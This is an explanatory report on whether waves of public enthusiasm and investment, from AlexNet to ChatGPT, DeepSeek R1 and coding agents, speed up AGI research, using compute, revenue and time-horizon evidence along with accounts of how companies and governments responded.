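# How public enthusiasm and funding surges affect the pace of AGI research and the movement of researchers

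## The claim that enthusiasm speeds up AGI research

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do. Forecasters define it differently, so a forecast date for AGI means little unless the definition is given. Several frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, are trying to build it.

Interest in that effort has grown in bursts. A prominent model appears, and attention, investment and the number of researchers entering the field all rise quickly. This is a surge. Many people think that surges bring AGI sooner. If they are right, a company that releases an impressive product also moves the date of AGI, perhaps without meaning to, and a forecast that ignores the mood of investors will miss something. Most of the evidence comes from six cases:

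- 2012: AlexNet, a program for recognising images, won a leading contest by a wide margin and turned computer scientists towards deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on examples.
- March 2016: AlphaGo, from Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go.
- 2020: GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, wrote fluent text and picked up new tasks from a few examples.
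- November 2022: ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, gave the general public a language model to talk to.
- January 2025: DeepSeek R1, from a Chinese company, came close to the best American reasoning models, and anyone could download it.
- 2026: coding agents, AI systems that write and test software largely on their own, spread through companies and through the labs themselves.

The cases differ. DeepSeek R1 drew attention largely because it seemed cheap, and Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the AI hype* treats the company's arrival as a sign that newcomers will need less capital. With coding agents, part of the surge is happening inside the research process. The research group Epoch AI reported in its *Data Insights* in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at list prices, had recently been doubling about every month.

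### From one release to the next

The claim describes a cycle in which a company releases a model that surprises people, and the press, customers and rival companies take notice. The attention draws investors, as well as students and engineers who would otherwise have worked on something else. With more money and more people, research goes faster, so the next striking model comes out sooner and attention rises again.

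OpenAI's business strategy relies on a version of this claim. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar (2026), describes a "flywheel" in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, in which spending on computing power produces better models, which attract users and bring in revenue to pay for more computing power. OpenAI's *The work now within reach* adds that customers' needs help guide the research, so enthusiasm may affect its direction as well as its speed.

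*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025), a more critical account of the loop from the sociology of technology, argues that promises of AGI keep attracting money because they are set too far in the future for anyone to check now. Vague promises also survive disappointment better than narrow ones, since their backers can restate them. On this view, attention and investment can keep feeding each other while the research delivers little, and hype only sometimes leads to breakthroughs.

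Each step in the causal chain can fail, starting with the step from a release to public attention. *Ask Me Anything* (2026), a study of how ChatGPT became famous, describes its rise as "a well-orchestrated social phenomenon" and looks at the people who started and steered it. If the study is right, the size of a surge in attention is a poor guide to the size of the technical advance that triggered it.

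Attention may also fail to bring lasting funding. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (June 2026) noted that Anthropic could be one of three American companies to go public that year at over $1 trillion each, a valuation no company had ever had when joining a US exchange. It also reported that some corporate customers were reconsidering their AI bills and looking at cheaper models. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn that companies may cut their investment sharply if revenue disappoints.

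Only some of the money spent on AI compute pays for AGI research. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI accounted for only 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Adding Anthropic, xAI and the labs inside Google and Meta probably still leaves the total under half, and the labs use part of their share to serve customers. Friar writes that OpenAI has to commit to computing capacity years in advance, so money raised at the height of a surge may pay for chips that come into use after the excitement has passed.

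Finally, extra research may produce less progress than it used to. Bengio and colleagues put the computing cost of a current frontier training run at about $500 million and that of the next generation at $1 billion to $10 billion. If each improvement costs several times as much as the last, doubling the funding falls far short of doubling the speed of progress. A model that is better than its predecessor can also disappoint a public that expected more, in which case the progress does not lead to more enthusiasm.

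### How to measure research and progress

Training compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication). Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra took 100 million times as much as AlexNet had 11 years earlier, according to Human Progress' *Training computation of notable AI has doubled every six months*.

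Before training a finished model, researchers test many ideas at smaller scale, using what is called research compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and that only 9.6% went to the final training of released models. The rest paid for experiments, basic research, generating synthetic training data and similar work. A funding surge could therefore speed up research considerably without making the largest training run any larger.

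Algorithmic progress means improvements in method that give the same capability for less training compute. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5 probably took less training compute than the earlier GPT-4.5, yet Bengio and colleagues note that it does better on a range of tests, including one of PhD-level science questions. Anyone who looked only at training compute would have seen a step backwards. Such a decrease is unusual, since training compute usually grows about a hundredfold from one numbered GPT model to the next, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*.

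Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gains from algorithmic progress. If a lab uses five times as much compute as before, with methods three times as efficient, its effective compute rises fifteenfold. Bengio and colleagues report that training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year and efficiency two- to sixfold. These figures imply that effective compute grows ten- to thirtyfold a year. The range comes entirely from uncertainty about efficiency gains, which are harder to measure than compute.

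These quantities all describe what goes into a model. A common measure of what a model can do is its time horizon, which is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, explains its method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It pays professionals to do a set of tasks, most of them in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks and fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. For GPT-5 it was about 2 hours and 17 minutes.

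That figure describes how hard the tasks are, and the agent usually finishes them several times faster than a person. The agent does not have an even chance of success on every task of that length. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

Growth in the time horizon should also be interpreted with care. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) recomputed the figures for 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. METR regards its measurements above 16 hours as unreliable because the test set has too few tasks that hard. This has become a practical problem with the strongest models. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving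 rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

### Activity, progress and timing

Arguments about surges tend to run three questions together. Did activity rise? Did progress rise? Would both have risen anyway, a little later?

It is easy to show that activity increased during the ChatGPT surge. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of newly sold AI chips grew about sixfold in 2023, compared with roughly 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Individual companies grew faster still. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

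Progress did speed up on METR's measure. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of about 196 days for the whole period since 2019, or growth of about 3.6-fold a year. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* (2026) finds a much steeper trend from 2024 on, at 10-fold a year. The surge in spending and the rise in the rate of progress therefore happened within about a year of each other. This timing doesn't establish whether the spending caused the faster progress, or what would have happened without ChatGPT.

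Counterfactual acceleration is how much sooner something happens than it would have without a particular event. An early argument about it took place in the comments on Paul Christiano's *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), a post about the training method that helped make ChatGPT usable. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, guessed that ChatGPT had done as much for AI research as $10 billion of new investment. Christiano, one of the method's pioneers, disagreed. He argued that ChatGPT had such an impact because people had underestimated what language models could already do, and that they would soon have found out anyway, probably when OpenAI released GPT-4. He thought it made more sense to ask how much investment the release had brought forward, and by how long.

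GPT-4 came out in March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT. Suppose it would have excited investors just as much by itself. Then ChatGPT brought a large sum of money forward by about four months and added nothing to the total. AGI would come sooner by less than four months, since money is only one of the things research needs. The headline figure of billions of dollars is compatible with a very small change in the date. (The estimates that Habryka and Christiano went on to make were in weeks.)

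Christiano also objected to crediting any single event with the boom. The founding of OpenAI, Google's decisions, Microsoft's willingness to invest and the release of GPT-3 all had some claim to have caused it, and if each gets a large share of the credit, the shares soon add up to more than the whole boom. A later reply in the thread softened this objection. The effects of independent causes add up by their squares, so a hundred causes that each shift investment by $10 billion would typically move the total by about $100 billion rather than $1 trillion. This leaves room for more large causes than simple addition suggests, but not for an unlimited number.

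### Why the evidence is hard to read

The claim that enthusiasm speeds up AGI research is hard to test because there is no comparison group, as there would be in a medical trial. Researchers can't observe how 2023 would have gone if ChatGPT had not been released. The six cases at the start are also a biased sample, because people remember the releases that set off surges and forget the ones that did not.

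Comparing the years before and after a release does not reliably show the release's effect, because most of the relevant quantities were already growing. According to Human Progress, the training compute of notable AI systems went from doubling about every 21 months to doubling about every six months as deep learning took off around 2010. A simple comparison would credit AlexNet, which was released in 2012, with a change that may have begun two years earlier.

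When several inputs to AI research grow steadily together, it is hard to isolate the effect of any one of them. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) compare OpenAI's compute for research and training with the time horizons of its models from 2018 to 2025. On a logarithmic scale, where growth at a constant rate makes a straight line, the two lines are nearly parallel. Whitfill and colleagues conclude that if compute grew half as fast, the time horizon would too. This conclusion depends on their stated assumption that algorithmic progress is limited by compute for experiments and not by researchers' labour. When they add labour to the model and let it grow at about the same rate as compute, they get the same equation, so the historical record fits an explanation based on compute alone and one based on both compute and labour equally well.

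They also made a more controlled comparison, using Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each is a family of models of different sizes trained with the same methods. Within both families, time horizon rose with training compute at a similar rate across a roughly ten-thousandfold range of compute. This is fairly good evidence that compute improves models, although it comes from only two families and the gains level off somewhat at the top. It isn't evidence about whether a release brings in more compute than would have arrived anyway.

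Causation can also run in both directions. OpenAI's computing capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to about 1.9 in 2025, while its annualised revenue grew from $2 billion to more than $20 billion. Friar believes even more compute would have brought in customers faster, but in the flywheel, revenue also pays for compute. The figures are consistent with compute driving revenue, revenue driving compute, or investors' hopes driving both.

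Releases result from earlier investment. OpenAI had already trained the base version of GPT-4 when ChatGPT appeared, so the ChatGPT surge explains little of what GPT-4 could do. Money from a surge shows up in models a year or more later, by which time other things have changed. In 2023 Nvidia's new H100 chip led the growth in computing capacity, and buyers might have wanted it even without ChatGPT. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* attributes the faster progress since 2024 to labs rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. The post forecasts a slower pace once this takes up a sizeable part of compute spending. The expansion cost money, some of which may have come from the surge.

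By 2026 AI systems were doing enough research to be a separate cause of faster progress. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, breaks into two conditions. Progress must be at least twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and the speed-up must plausibly come from AI doing the research rather than from more compute or other inputs. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. The second condition is harder to check, even from inside a company. METR's staff had unusually deep access for their *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but still found that much of the confidential evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

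## How a model release changes the plans of rivals, investors and governments

ChatGPT's release is the best documented of the six cases. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, later sued the company, and the lawsuit made many private emails and messages public. These records and press reports from the time make it possible to check whether ChatGPT caused each decision that followed it.

### What was new in ChatGPT

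Very little of the technology behind ChatGPT was new. OpenAI (2022) introduced it as a "sibling" of InstructGPT, an earlier model trained to follow instructions. The company used almost the same method for both, starting ChatGPT from a GPT-3.5 model that had finished training early that year. People wrote sample conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and the model learned to imitate them. People then ranked alternative answers to the same message, and OpenAI used the rankings to train a second model to predict which answers people prefer. The second model's scores served as the reward in further training.

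John Schulman and Jan Leike, who worked on ChatGPT, said in MIT Technology Review's *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (2023) that its raw capabilities barely differed from those of earlier models, and that outside developers had been able to use the same basic models for almost a year. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had expected one of those developers to build a popular chatbot, although OpenAI's rules prohibited many kinds. In The Singju Post's *Transcript of Lex Fridman Podcast with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, he attributes ChatGPT's success to usability, by which he means the training on human feedback and the chat window.

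Other companies had chatbots too. Meta released one called BlenderBot in August 2022, and *Ask Me Anything* describes it as a flop that gave wrong answers. Most AI laboratories thought it unacceptable to release a chatbot that made things up, according to Analytics India Magazine, but OpenAI was more willing to risk it.

Even OpenAI had doubts about ChatGPT. Willison (2025) quotes a Forbes report that the company shelved the chatbot in autumn 2022 to work on more specialised products. It reversed that decision in November, after those products had failed to catch on with staff and image generators such as Stable Diffusion had caused a boom. ChatGPT was therefore partly a reaction to other companies' releases. According to an account quoted by Willison (2023), some employees bet on how many people would try it in the first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. It had a million users within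 five days.

The Swiss bank UBS estimated from web traffic that ChatGPT had about 57 million monthly users in December, as Gizmodo reported, and 100 million in January. TikTok took about nine months to reach 100 million and Instagram two and a half years, according to Cyprus Mail (2023). UBS also estimated that ChatGPT had about 13 million daily visitors in January. But around the end of that month, Altman told Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, that it had 6 million daily users, which was all it had capacity for, and that OpenAI had turned away 50 million people who tried to sign up, according to court documents reviewed by GeekWire. UBS may have counted some of those people.

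The crowding led OpenAI to hurry out a paid subscription, which went on sale on 1 February 2023. Altman told Nadella that the shortage of capacity was the only real reason for the hurry. By July 2026 OpenAI was reporting more than a billion active users, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026).

### Google's code red

Google's management declared a "code red" in December 2022, within three weeks of ChatGPT's release. 9to5Google's *Google at ‘code red’ over ChatGPT*, relaying a New York Times report, says chief executive Sundar Pichai moved teams from other work to AI prototypes and products, with a May conference as the deadline. Tabahriti's *Google called on cofounders Larry Page and Sergey Brin in ChatGPT fightback* reports that the company also called in its founders. According to The Decoder, managers then wanted generative AI in every Google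 service with more than a billion users within a few months.

The evidence that ChatGPT caused the reassignments at Google is strong. The New York Times, which had an internal memo and an audio recording, reported that they were a response to the threat from ChatGPT. Google already had capable language models, so the main change was how quickly it turned them into products. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who then worked at Google, gave a slightly different account, which *Ask Me Anything* quotes. He said "the end of the holiday period" came when Microsoft put a chatbot into its search engine, Bing. The Bing chatbot, released in February 2023, threatened Google's main source of profit more directly than ChatGPT did as a free research preview.

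In April 2023 Google merged its two AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, into Google DeepMind. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, announced the merger as a way to speed up progress and did not mention ChatGPT. The evidence for a link is circumstantial. Google had just fallen behind a smaller competitor, and both laboratories needed scarce computing power to train large models. But that duplication was years old, and Google might have ended it anyway. ChatGPT probably influenced the timing of the merger more than the idea of merging.

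### Microsoft's $10 billion

Microsoft announced a new investment in OpenAI, reportedly worth $10 billion, on 23 January 2023, less than eight weeks after ChatGPT came out. But Microsoft was already preparing to invest $10 billion in April 2022, according to GeekWire's report on Nadella's testimony. Nadella wrote in an email that month that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. The companies began negotiating that summer. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reportedly in advanced talks to raise funding from Microsoft* (2022) relayed press reports of the talks in October, and documents sent to investors gave the end of 2022 as the target for closing a deal, according to Fortune (2023).

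ChatGPT therefore did not start the deal. It may have affected the final terms or made the deal easier to defend, but the published evidence is inconclusive. Before the launch, Microsoft's support depended on ordinary commercial results. Mira Murati, then an OpenAI executive, testified that Altman had told her it was important to reach $100 million in revenue in 2022 for Microsoft to keep investing.

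The court documents also show why Microsoft made its first large investment, of $1 billion, in 2019. Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer, had looked into how far Microsoft lagged behind Google in training models, and wrote in an email that he "got very, very worried". Nadella forwarded the email to his finance chief to explain why he wanted the deal. A competitor's progress can evidently prompt a large investment without any public excitement.

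Some of the resources OpenAI gained came from other AI research. Nadella testified that Microsoft could not afford to build separate supercomputers for itself and OpenAI, so it diverted computing resources from its own AI teams. Counting the whole $10 billion as extra research would therefore overstate the effect.

### New entrants and governments

Google announced its chatbot Bard, and the Chinese company Baidu announced Ernie, roughly three months after ChatGPT's release, according to Analytics India Magazine. Both companies could respond so fast because they already had language models. Anthropic had trained a similar chatbot before ChatGPT appeared, but had used it for research without publicizing it. It released Claude to customers in March 2023.

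The evidence is weaker for start-ups founded after the release. Mistral, a French company started by former DeepMind and Meta researchers, raised €105 million in June 2023, when it was a few weeks old and had no product. Investors would probably have offered less a year earlier. But the founders had worked on language models for years and might have left their employers anyway.

Governments mostly responded with rules at first. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT for about a month in spring 2023 over privacy. The link to the release is certain because the order was about ChatGPT itself. Other political reactions were less direct. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, told the European Parliament about the "risk of extinction from AI", quoting a statement that AI researchers and executives had signed that May, when excitement over ChatGPT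 was at its height.

### DeepSeek R1

DeepSeek R1 at first looked like a reason to spend less. A paper on DeepSeek's previous model, V3, had put the cost of its final training run at about $5.6 million. If good models were that cheap, AI companies might need far fewer chips. On 27 January 2025, a week after R1's release, the chipmaker Nvidia lost about 17% of its market value, or nearly $600 billion, the largest one-day loss for any company in US stock market history. The $5.6 million excluded earlier research and experiments, which Denain and Wu estimate take up most of OpenAI's development compute.

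The largest American buyers of chips did not cut back. Within two weeks, Microsoft and Meta stood by their existing plans, while Alphabet and Amazon announced capital spending of about $75 billion and $100 billion for the year, well above what they spent in 2024. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, responded to the panic by citing the Jevons paradox, named after a 19th-century economist who observed that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal. Similarly, if AI becomes cheaper to use, people may use so much more of it that total spending rises.

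This explains why the companies did not see R1 as a reason to stop, but it does not show that R1 made them spend more, since data centres take months or years to plan. The White House announced Stargate, a project to build data centres for OpenAI, one day after R1's release, too soon to have been a reaction.

R1's effect on release schedules is easier to establish. On the day Nvidia's shares fell, Altman wrote on X that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". Later that week, he said the company had been on the wrong side of history about open models and needed a different strategy. That August, OpenAI released two models that anyone could download.

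In China, R1 brought DeepSeek political favour. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, attended a meeting between President Xi Jinping and leading entrepreneurs in February 2025. In March the government announced a venture fund that it hoped would attract about 1 trillion yuan ($138 billion) over 20 years for AI and other advanced technologies, including quantum computing. R1 may have made it easier to win support for the fund, but Beijing had made AI a priority long before, and a fund of that size and breadth was probably already in preparation. It is also unclear how much R1 influenced Alibaba's promise in late February to spend at least 380 billion yuan on AI and cloud computing over three years. The promise came weeks after R1, but Alibaba had successful models of its own.

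### OpenAI's code red

In December 2025, as Google's Gemini gained users, Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI, just as Google had done three years earlier. His memo promised a new reasoning model within a week that beat Gemini 3 in OpenAI's internal tests, according to Fortune (2025), and conceded that ChatGPT needed major improvements. A better model from a competitor threatened OpenAI's funding as well as its reputation, because the company was counting on raising another $100 billion and had to keep subscription revenue growing to satisfy investors.

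According to press reports of the memo, OpenAI would put off work on advertising, shopping and health products to concentrate on ChatGPT. The promised model, GPT-5.2, came out on 11 December, but executives said it had been in the works for months. In January 2026 OpenAI announced it would begin testing advertisements after all. The code red clearly moved staff and changed priorities for a while, but it cannot explain a model that was nearly finished when Altman wrote the memo.

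### How promises attract resources

Sociologists had studied reactions like these long before ChatGPT. Harro van Lente's *Promising Technology* (1993) describes how a promise can turn into a requirement. If enough people accept a claim about what a technology will be able to do, funders set money aside for it, and the researchers who take the money then have to deliver. Competitors who doubt the claim may also join in, because staying out would leave them behind if it came true. In a 2006 review of this research, Mads Borup, Nik Brown, Kornelia Konrad and van Lente argued that expectations help bring about the future they describe by attracting money and allies and by giving people who have never met a common plan.

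Google's position in early 2023 fits this account well. Even if Pichai doubted that chatbots would replace search, he had reason to act if he believed that being wrong would badly damage Google.

Promises often fail to attract support, however, as OpenAI's early dealings with Microsoft show. In 2017 Altman asked Microsoft for the computing power to train an AI system that could beat the best human players of the video game Dota 2. He told Nadella it would be "the most impressive thing yet in the history of AI". A Microsoft executive liked the publicity but thought the deal would cost too much, and the company declined. Its head of AI research wrote in early 2018 that he had seen no sign of an immediate breakthrough in AGI at OpenAI. Microsoft invested in 2019, after its leaders had become worried about Google and decided that OpenAI's work on language models was promising.

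Recent studies of AI hype concentrate on the language of promises. *Ask Me Anything* examines the websites of six chatbots, public statements by prominent technology figures and 86 New York Times articles published between November 2022 and August 2024. Its author, Jascha Bareis, found four recurring themes through close reading. Companies presented chatbots as sources of knowledge, the press dwelt on their uncanny behaviour and on a battle between technology giants, and public figures spoke of salvation and apocalypse. The battle language came more from the newspaper than from the executives, and Pichai said that the word "race" sometimes concerned him.

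A close reading of one newspaper can show how people talked about ChatGPT, but not how much money the talk attracted. The study also describes the hype as "well-orchestrated", which conflicts with the evidence from inside OpenAI. The company guessed 100,000 users and built a service that had to turn millions of people away, so it is unlikely to have planned a sensation. The study is more convincing on the period after the launch, when executives and journalists had reasons to keep the excitement going.

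In a theoretical argument based on statements and documents by leading figures in AGI, Belsunces Gonçalves says that hype makes an opportunity seem about to close, so investors commit money before they can check the promise. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, makes a similar argument about AGI and cites the US government's Strategic Computing Initiative as a warning. The government spent about $1 billion on the programme in the 1980s, driven by hopes of new military capabilities and fear of Japanese competition. The programme failed by its own standards and did not produce the expected technology.

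### When warnings attract builders

Fear can draw people to AGI as well as hope. In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for two decades that AGI could kill everyone, had done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else. Altman said that Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding when few investors took the subject seriously, and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Yudkowsky was a harsh critic of OpenAI, so the remark may have been partly a taunt, but independent evidence supports some of it.

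DeepMind's founders Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg met Peter Thiel, one of their first investors, through the 2010 Singularity Summit, a conference run by Yudkowsky's research institute. Legg shared Yudkowsky's concern about AI safety, and in a 2011 interview on LessWrong he ranked AI as the greatest risk of the century. But he and Hassabis had already wanted to build AGI for years, so Yudkowsky's circle probably affected how soon they found funding more than whether they tried to build it.

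Fear was part of OpenAI's plan from the beginning. Altman wrote to Musk in May 2015 that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. In its founding announcement that December, which the AI Now Institute quotes, the company said it was hard to imagine how much human-level AI could damage society "if built or used incorrectly". Altman and Musk also had ordinary ambitions, and the emails cannot show how much each motive counted. In 2018, after a call with one of OpenAI's founders, Microsoft's chief scientist, Eric Horvitz, suspected that even the Dota project was meant to show people why they should worry about AI, though he was guessing from outside the company.

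The AI Now Institute argues that those who warn most loudly about existential risk have sped up the industry as much as anyone. It reasons that warnings make AI systems seem more powerful than they are and encourage governments to treat AI as an arms race. It does not measure the effect, and a few founders' stories cannot show that warnings recruit more people than they put off. Musk is one of the clearer individual cases. Days after ChatGPT's release, he called it "scary good" and wrote that dangerously strong AI was not far away. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models and registered a new AI company, xAI.

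## How investment becomes computing power for research

A new lab such as xAI needs chips before it can test many ideas. Frontier labs get the money for chips from investors, lenders and customers, and that money can take from a few weeks to several years to become computing power that researchers can use. Much of the money in the published totals never pays for experiments.

### From a funding round to an experiment

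Raising the money is usually the quickest step. Anthropic raised $65 billion in a single round in late May 2026, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026), an analysis of the company's IPO prospectus. But announced sums can arrive in instalments. The investment firm InterCapital notes that Amazon committed another $25 billion to Anthropic in April 2026, with only $5 billion upfront.

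The lab then has to find chips. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little hardware and rent most of what they use from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Experiments can begin within weeks if a cloud company has spare machines, but otherwise the company must order chips and find somewhere to put them.

At the height of the ChatGPT surge in late 2023, buyers of Nvidia's H100 chip waited roughly eight to eleven months for their orders. By early 2024, the wait had fallen to three to four months. The main bottleneck was the advanced packaging that joins a processor to its memory. Mark Liu, then chairman of the chip manufacturer TSMC, said in September 2023 that the packaging shortage would last about a year and a half.

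A large data centre generally takes one to three years to build, and a grid connection can take longer. In 2024 the utility Dominion Energy warned that the biggest new data centres in northern Virginia might wait up to seven years for power. Companies can sometimes shorten these delays. xAI said it had its first data centre in Memphis running after 122 days. It installed the chips in an empty factory and generated much of the electricity on site with gas turbines.

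Because of these delays, labs sign contracts years ahead. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes $417 billion of Anthropic contracts that begin in 2026 or 2027 and last between one and 20 years. Other contracts, worth $125 billion to $150 billion, begin between 2028 and 2031. Some of the capacity Anthropic ordered during the 2026 surge will therefore arrive five years later.

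Researchers can use the chips as soon as they are running, but the public sees the results later. Denain and Wu assume that labs spend the research and development (R&D) compute for a model several months before they release it. They also assume that chips run at 15% to 35% of their maximum speed in the first long stage of training and at 5% to 20% in reinforcement learning. As labs do more reinforcement learning, the same chips therefore do fewer calculations.

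By autumn 2026, most of the money that investors had given Anthropic had not bought any compute. The company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). The unspent money may have helped it get compute indirectly, since suppliers are more willing to build for a customer that can clearly pay.

The cloud companies' spending also responds slowly to news. In February 2026, Epoch AI forecast that the largest technology companies would spend $155.1 billion on buildings and equipment in the first quarter. They spent $156.1 billion, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The forecast's accuracy may partly reflect that the quarter was already under way, but it also suggests that the companies had decided on most of the spending long before.

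### How much money is involved

The funding and capital spending figures below come from AIAIAI.FYI's *How much money is going into AI*, a running estimate that combines company filings with data from Crunchbase, which tracks investment in start-ups. Anthropic's results come from its amended prospectus, as reported by Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. OpenAI does not publish quarterly accounts, and its figures come from The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (November 2026).

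| Money | Period | Amount | What the figure includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venture funding for AI | 2025 | $211 billion | Investment in private AI companies of all kinds, worldwide |
| Venture funding for AI | Q1 2026 | $242 billion | As for 2025 |
| Venture funding for AI | Q2 2026 | About $143.5 billion | An estimate, equal to 70% of all venture funding that quarter |
| Venture funding for AI | Q3 2026 | $102 billion | As for 2025 |
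| Capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta | 2025 | $376.1 billion | Cash spent on buildings and equipment, for AI or anything else |
| Capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta | Q1–Q3 2026 | $496.7 billion | As for 2025 |
| Anthropic | Q3 2026 | Revenue $17.0 billion, operating loss $567 million | The loss includes $2.0 billion of donation charges that used no cash |
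| OpenAI | Q3 2026 | Revenue $10 billion, adjusted operating loss $10.9 billion | The adjusted loss leaves out some costs |

Venture funding fell by more than half between the first and third quarters of 2026. The drop may not mean that enthusiasm is fading, because a few enormous deals can move the total. Anthropic's May round equals about 45% of the estimate for the second quarter. Capital spending by the four companies rose over the same months and reached $201.9 billion in the third quarter, more than twice the quarterly average for 2025. If they spend as much in the fourth quarter, their total for 2026 will be about $699 billion. In April, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) gave the expected figure as nearly $700 billion.

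*Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic blamed its operating loss mainly on the donation charges and on $5.0 billion of compute rented at short notice. Without the donation charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Its net loss was far larger, at $23.3 billion, mostly because its convertible notes (loans that lenders can exchange for shares) had risen in value. Neither the donation charges nor the rise in the notes' value reduced the cash Anthropic had for chips.

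Anthropic had an adjusted operating profit of about $2.5 billion, a margin of 15%, while OpenAI's adjusted loss was larger than its revenue. The two companies may adjust their figures differently, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of more than $13 billion between their results.

### How customers came to pay for research

Friar's flywheel depends on customers paying for the next round of computing power, and revenue has grown fast enough to make this plausible. In *An update on AI’s most important number*, Josh You and Lynette Bye (2026) add together the annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) of OpenAI and Anthropic. The total tripled in 2024, grew more than fourfold in 2025, and rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026. Combining the companies matters because some of Anthropic's growth came from overtaking OpenAI.

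In spring 2026, Todd estimated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that frontier AI revenue was growing eightfold on an annualised basis, but warned that growth might slow once Anthropic had caught up. Anthropic's revenue growth then fell from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, which still amounts to almost fivefold growth a year.

Customer revenue can fund research only after it covers the cost of serving customers. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic had about $4.5 billion of revenue in 2025 and spent $2.7 billion of it on inference, or running finished models for customers. That left $1.8 billion, before paying any staff, toward an R&D compute bill of $4.1 billion, so investors had to cover most of the research.

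In the first half of 2026, Anthropic earned $16.3 billion in revenue and spent a total of $8.9 billion on compute. It took in $3.93 billion more cash than it used, according to Tully. Anthropic tracks its revenue per dollar of compute, which rose from under 70 cents in the last quarter of 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. According to the research firm Sacra, the ratio fell to $1.72 in the third quarter because compute spending grew by about 76% while revenue grew by 47%.

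Customers had replaced investors as Anthropic's main source of research money within about a year. OpenAI still depended on investors, so a change in their willingness to fund it would probably affect its research sooner than Anthropic's. Anthropic's compute spending has also been growing faster, about fourfold a year compared with threefold for OpenAI, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

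A lab that falls behind can lose revenue that would have funded its research. Mowshowitz blames Anthropic's weaker third quarter partly on users' dislike of several Claude Opus models and on strong competition from OpenAI's Astra. Customers who switch labs still pay for frontier research, so switching affects which lab does the research more than how much gets done. Price competition does more to reduce the total money available for research. Discounts, along with price cuts on new models, cost Anthropic about $600 million of revenue between the second and third quarters.

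### Signs of strain

The building boom has pushed capital spending at some very profitable companies above the cash from their operations. *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (The Next Web, October 2026) reported that Alphabet and Meta had reached this point, known as negative free cash flow. They can borrow or draw on savings for a while, but they can't keep raising spending this way indefinitely.

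Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (December 2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier. OpenAI said it was "rapidly growing". Two months is a short period, but the company had committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget.

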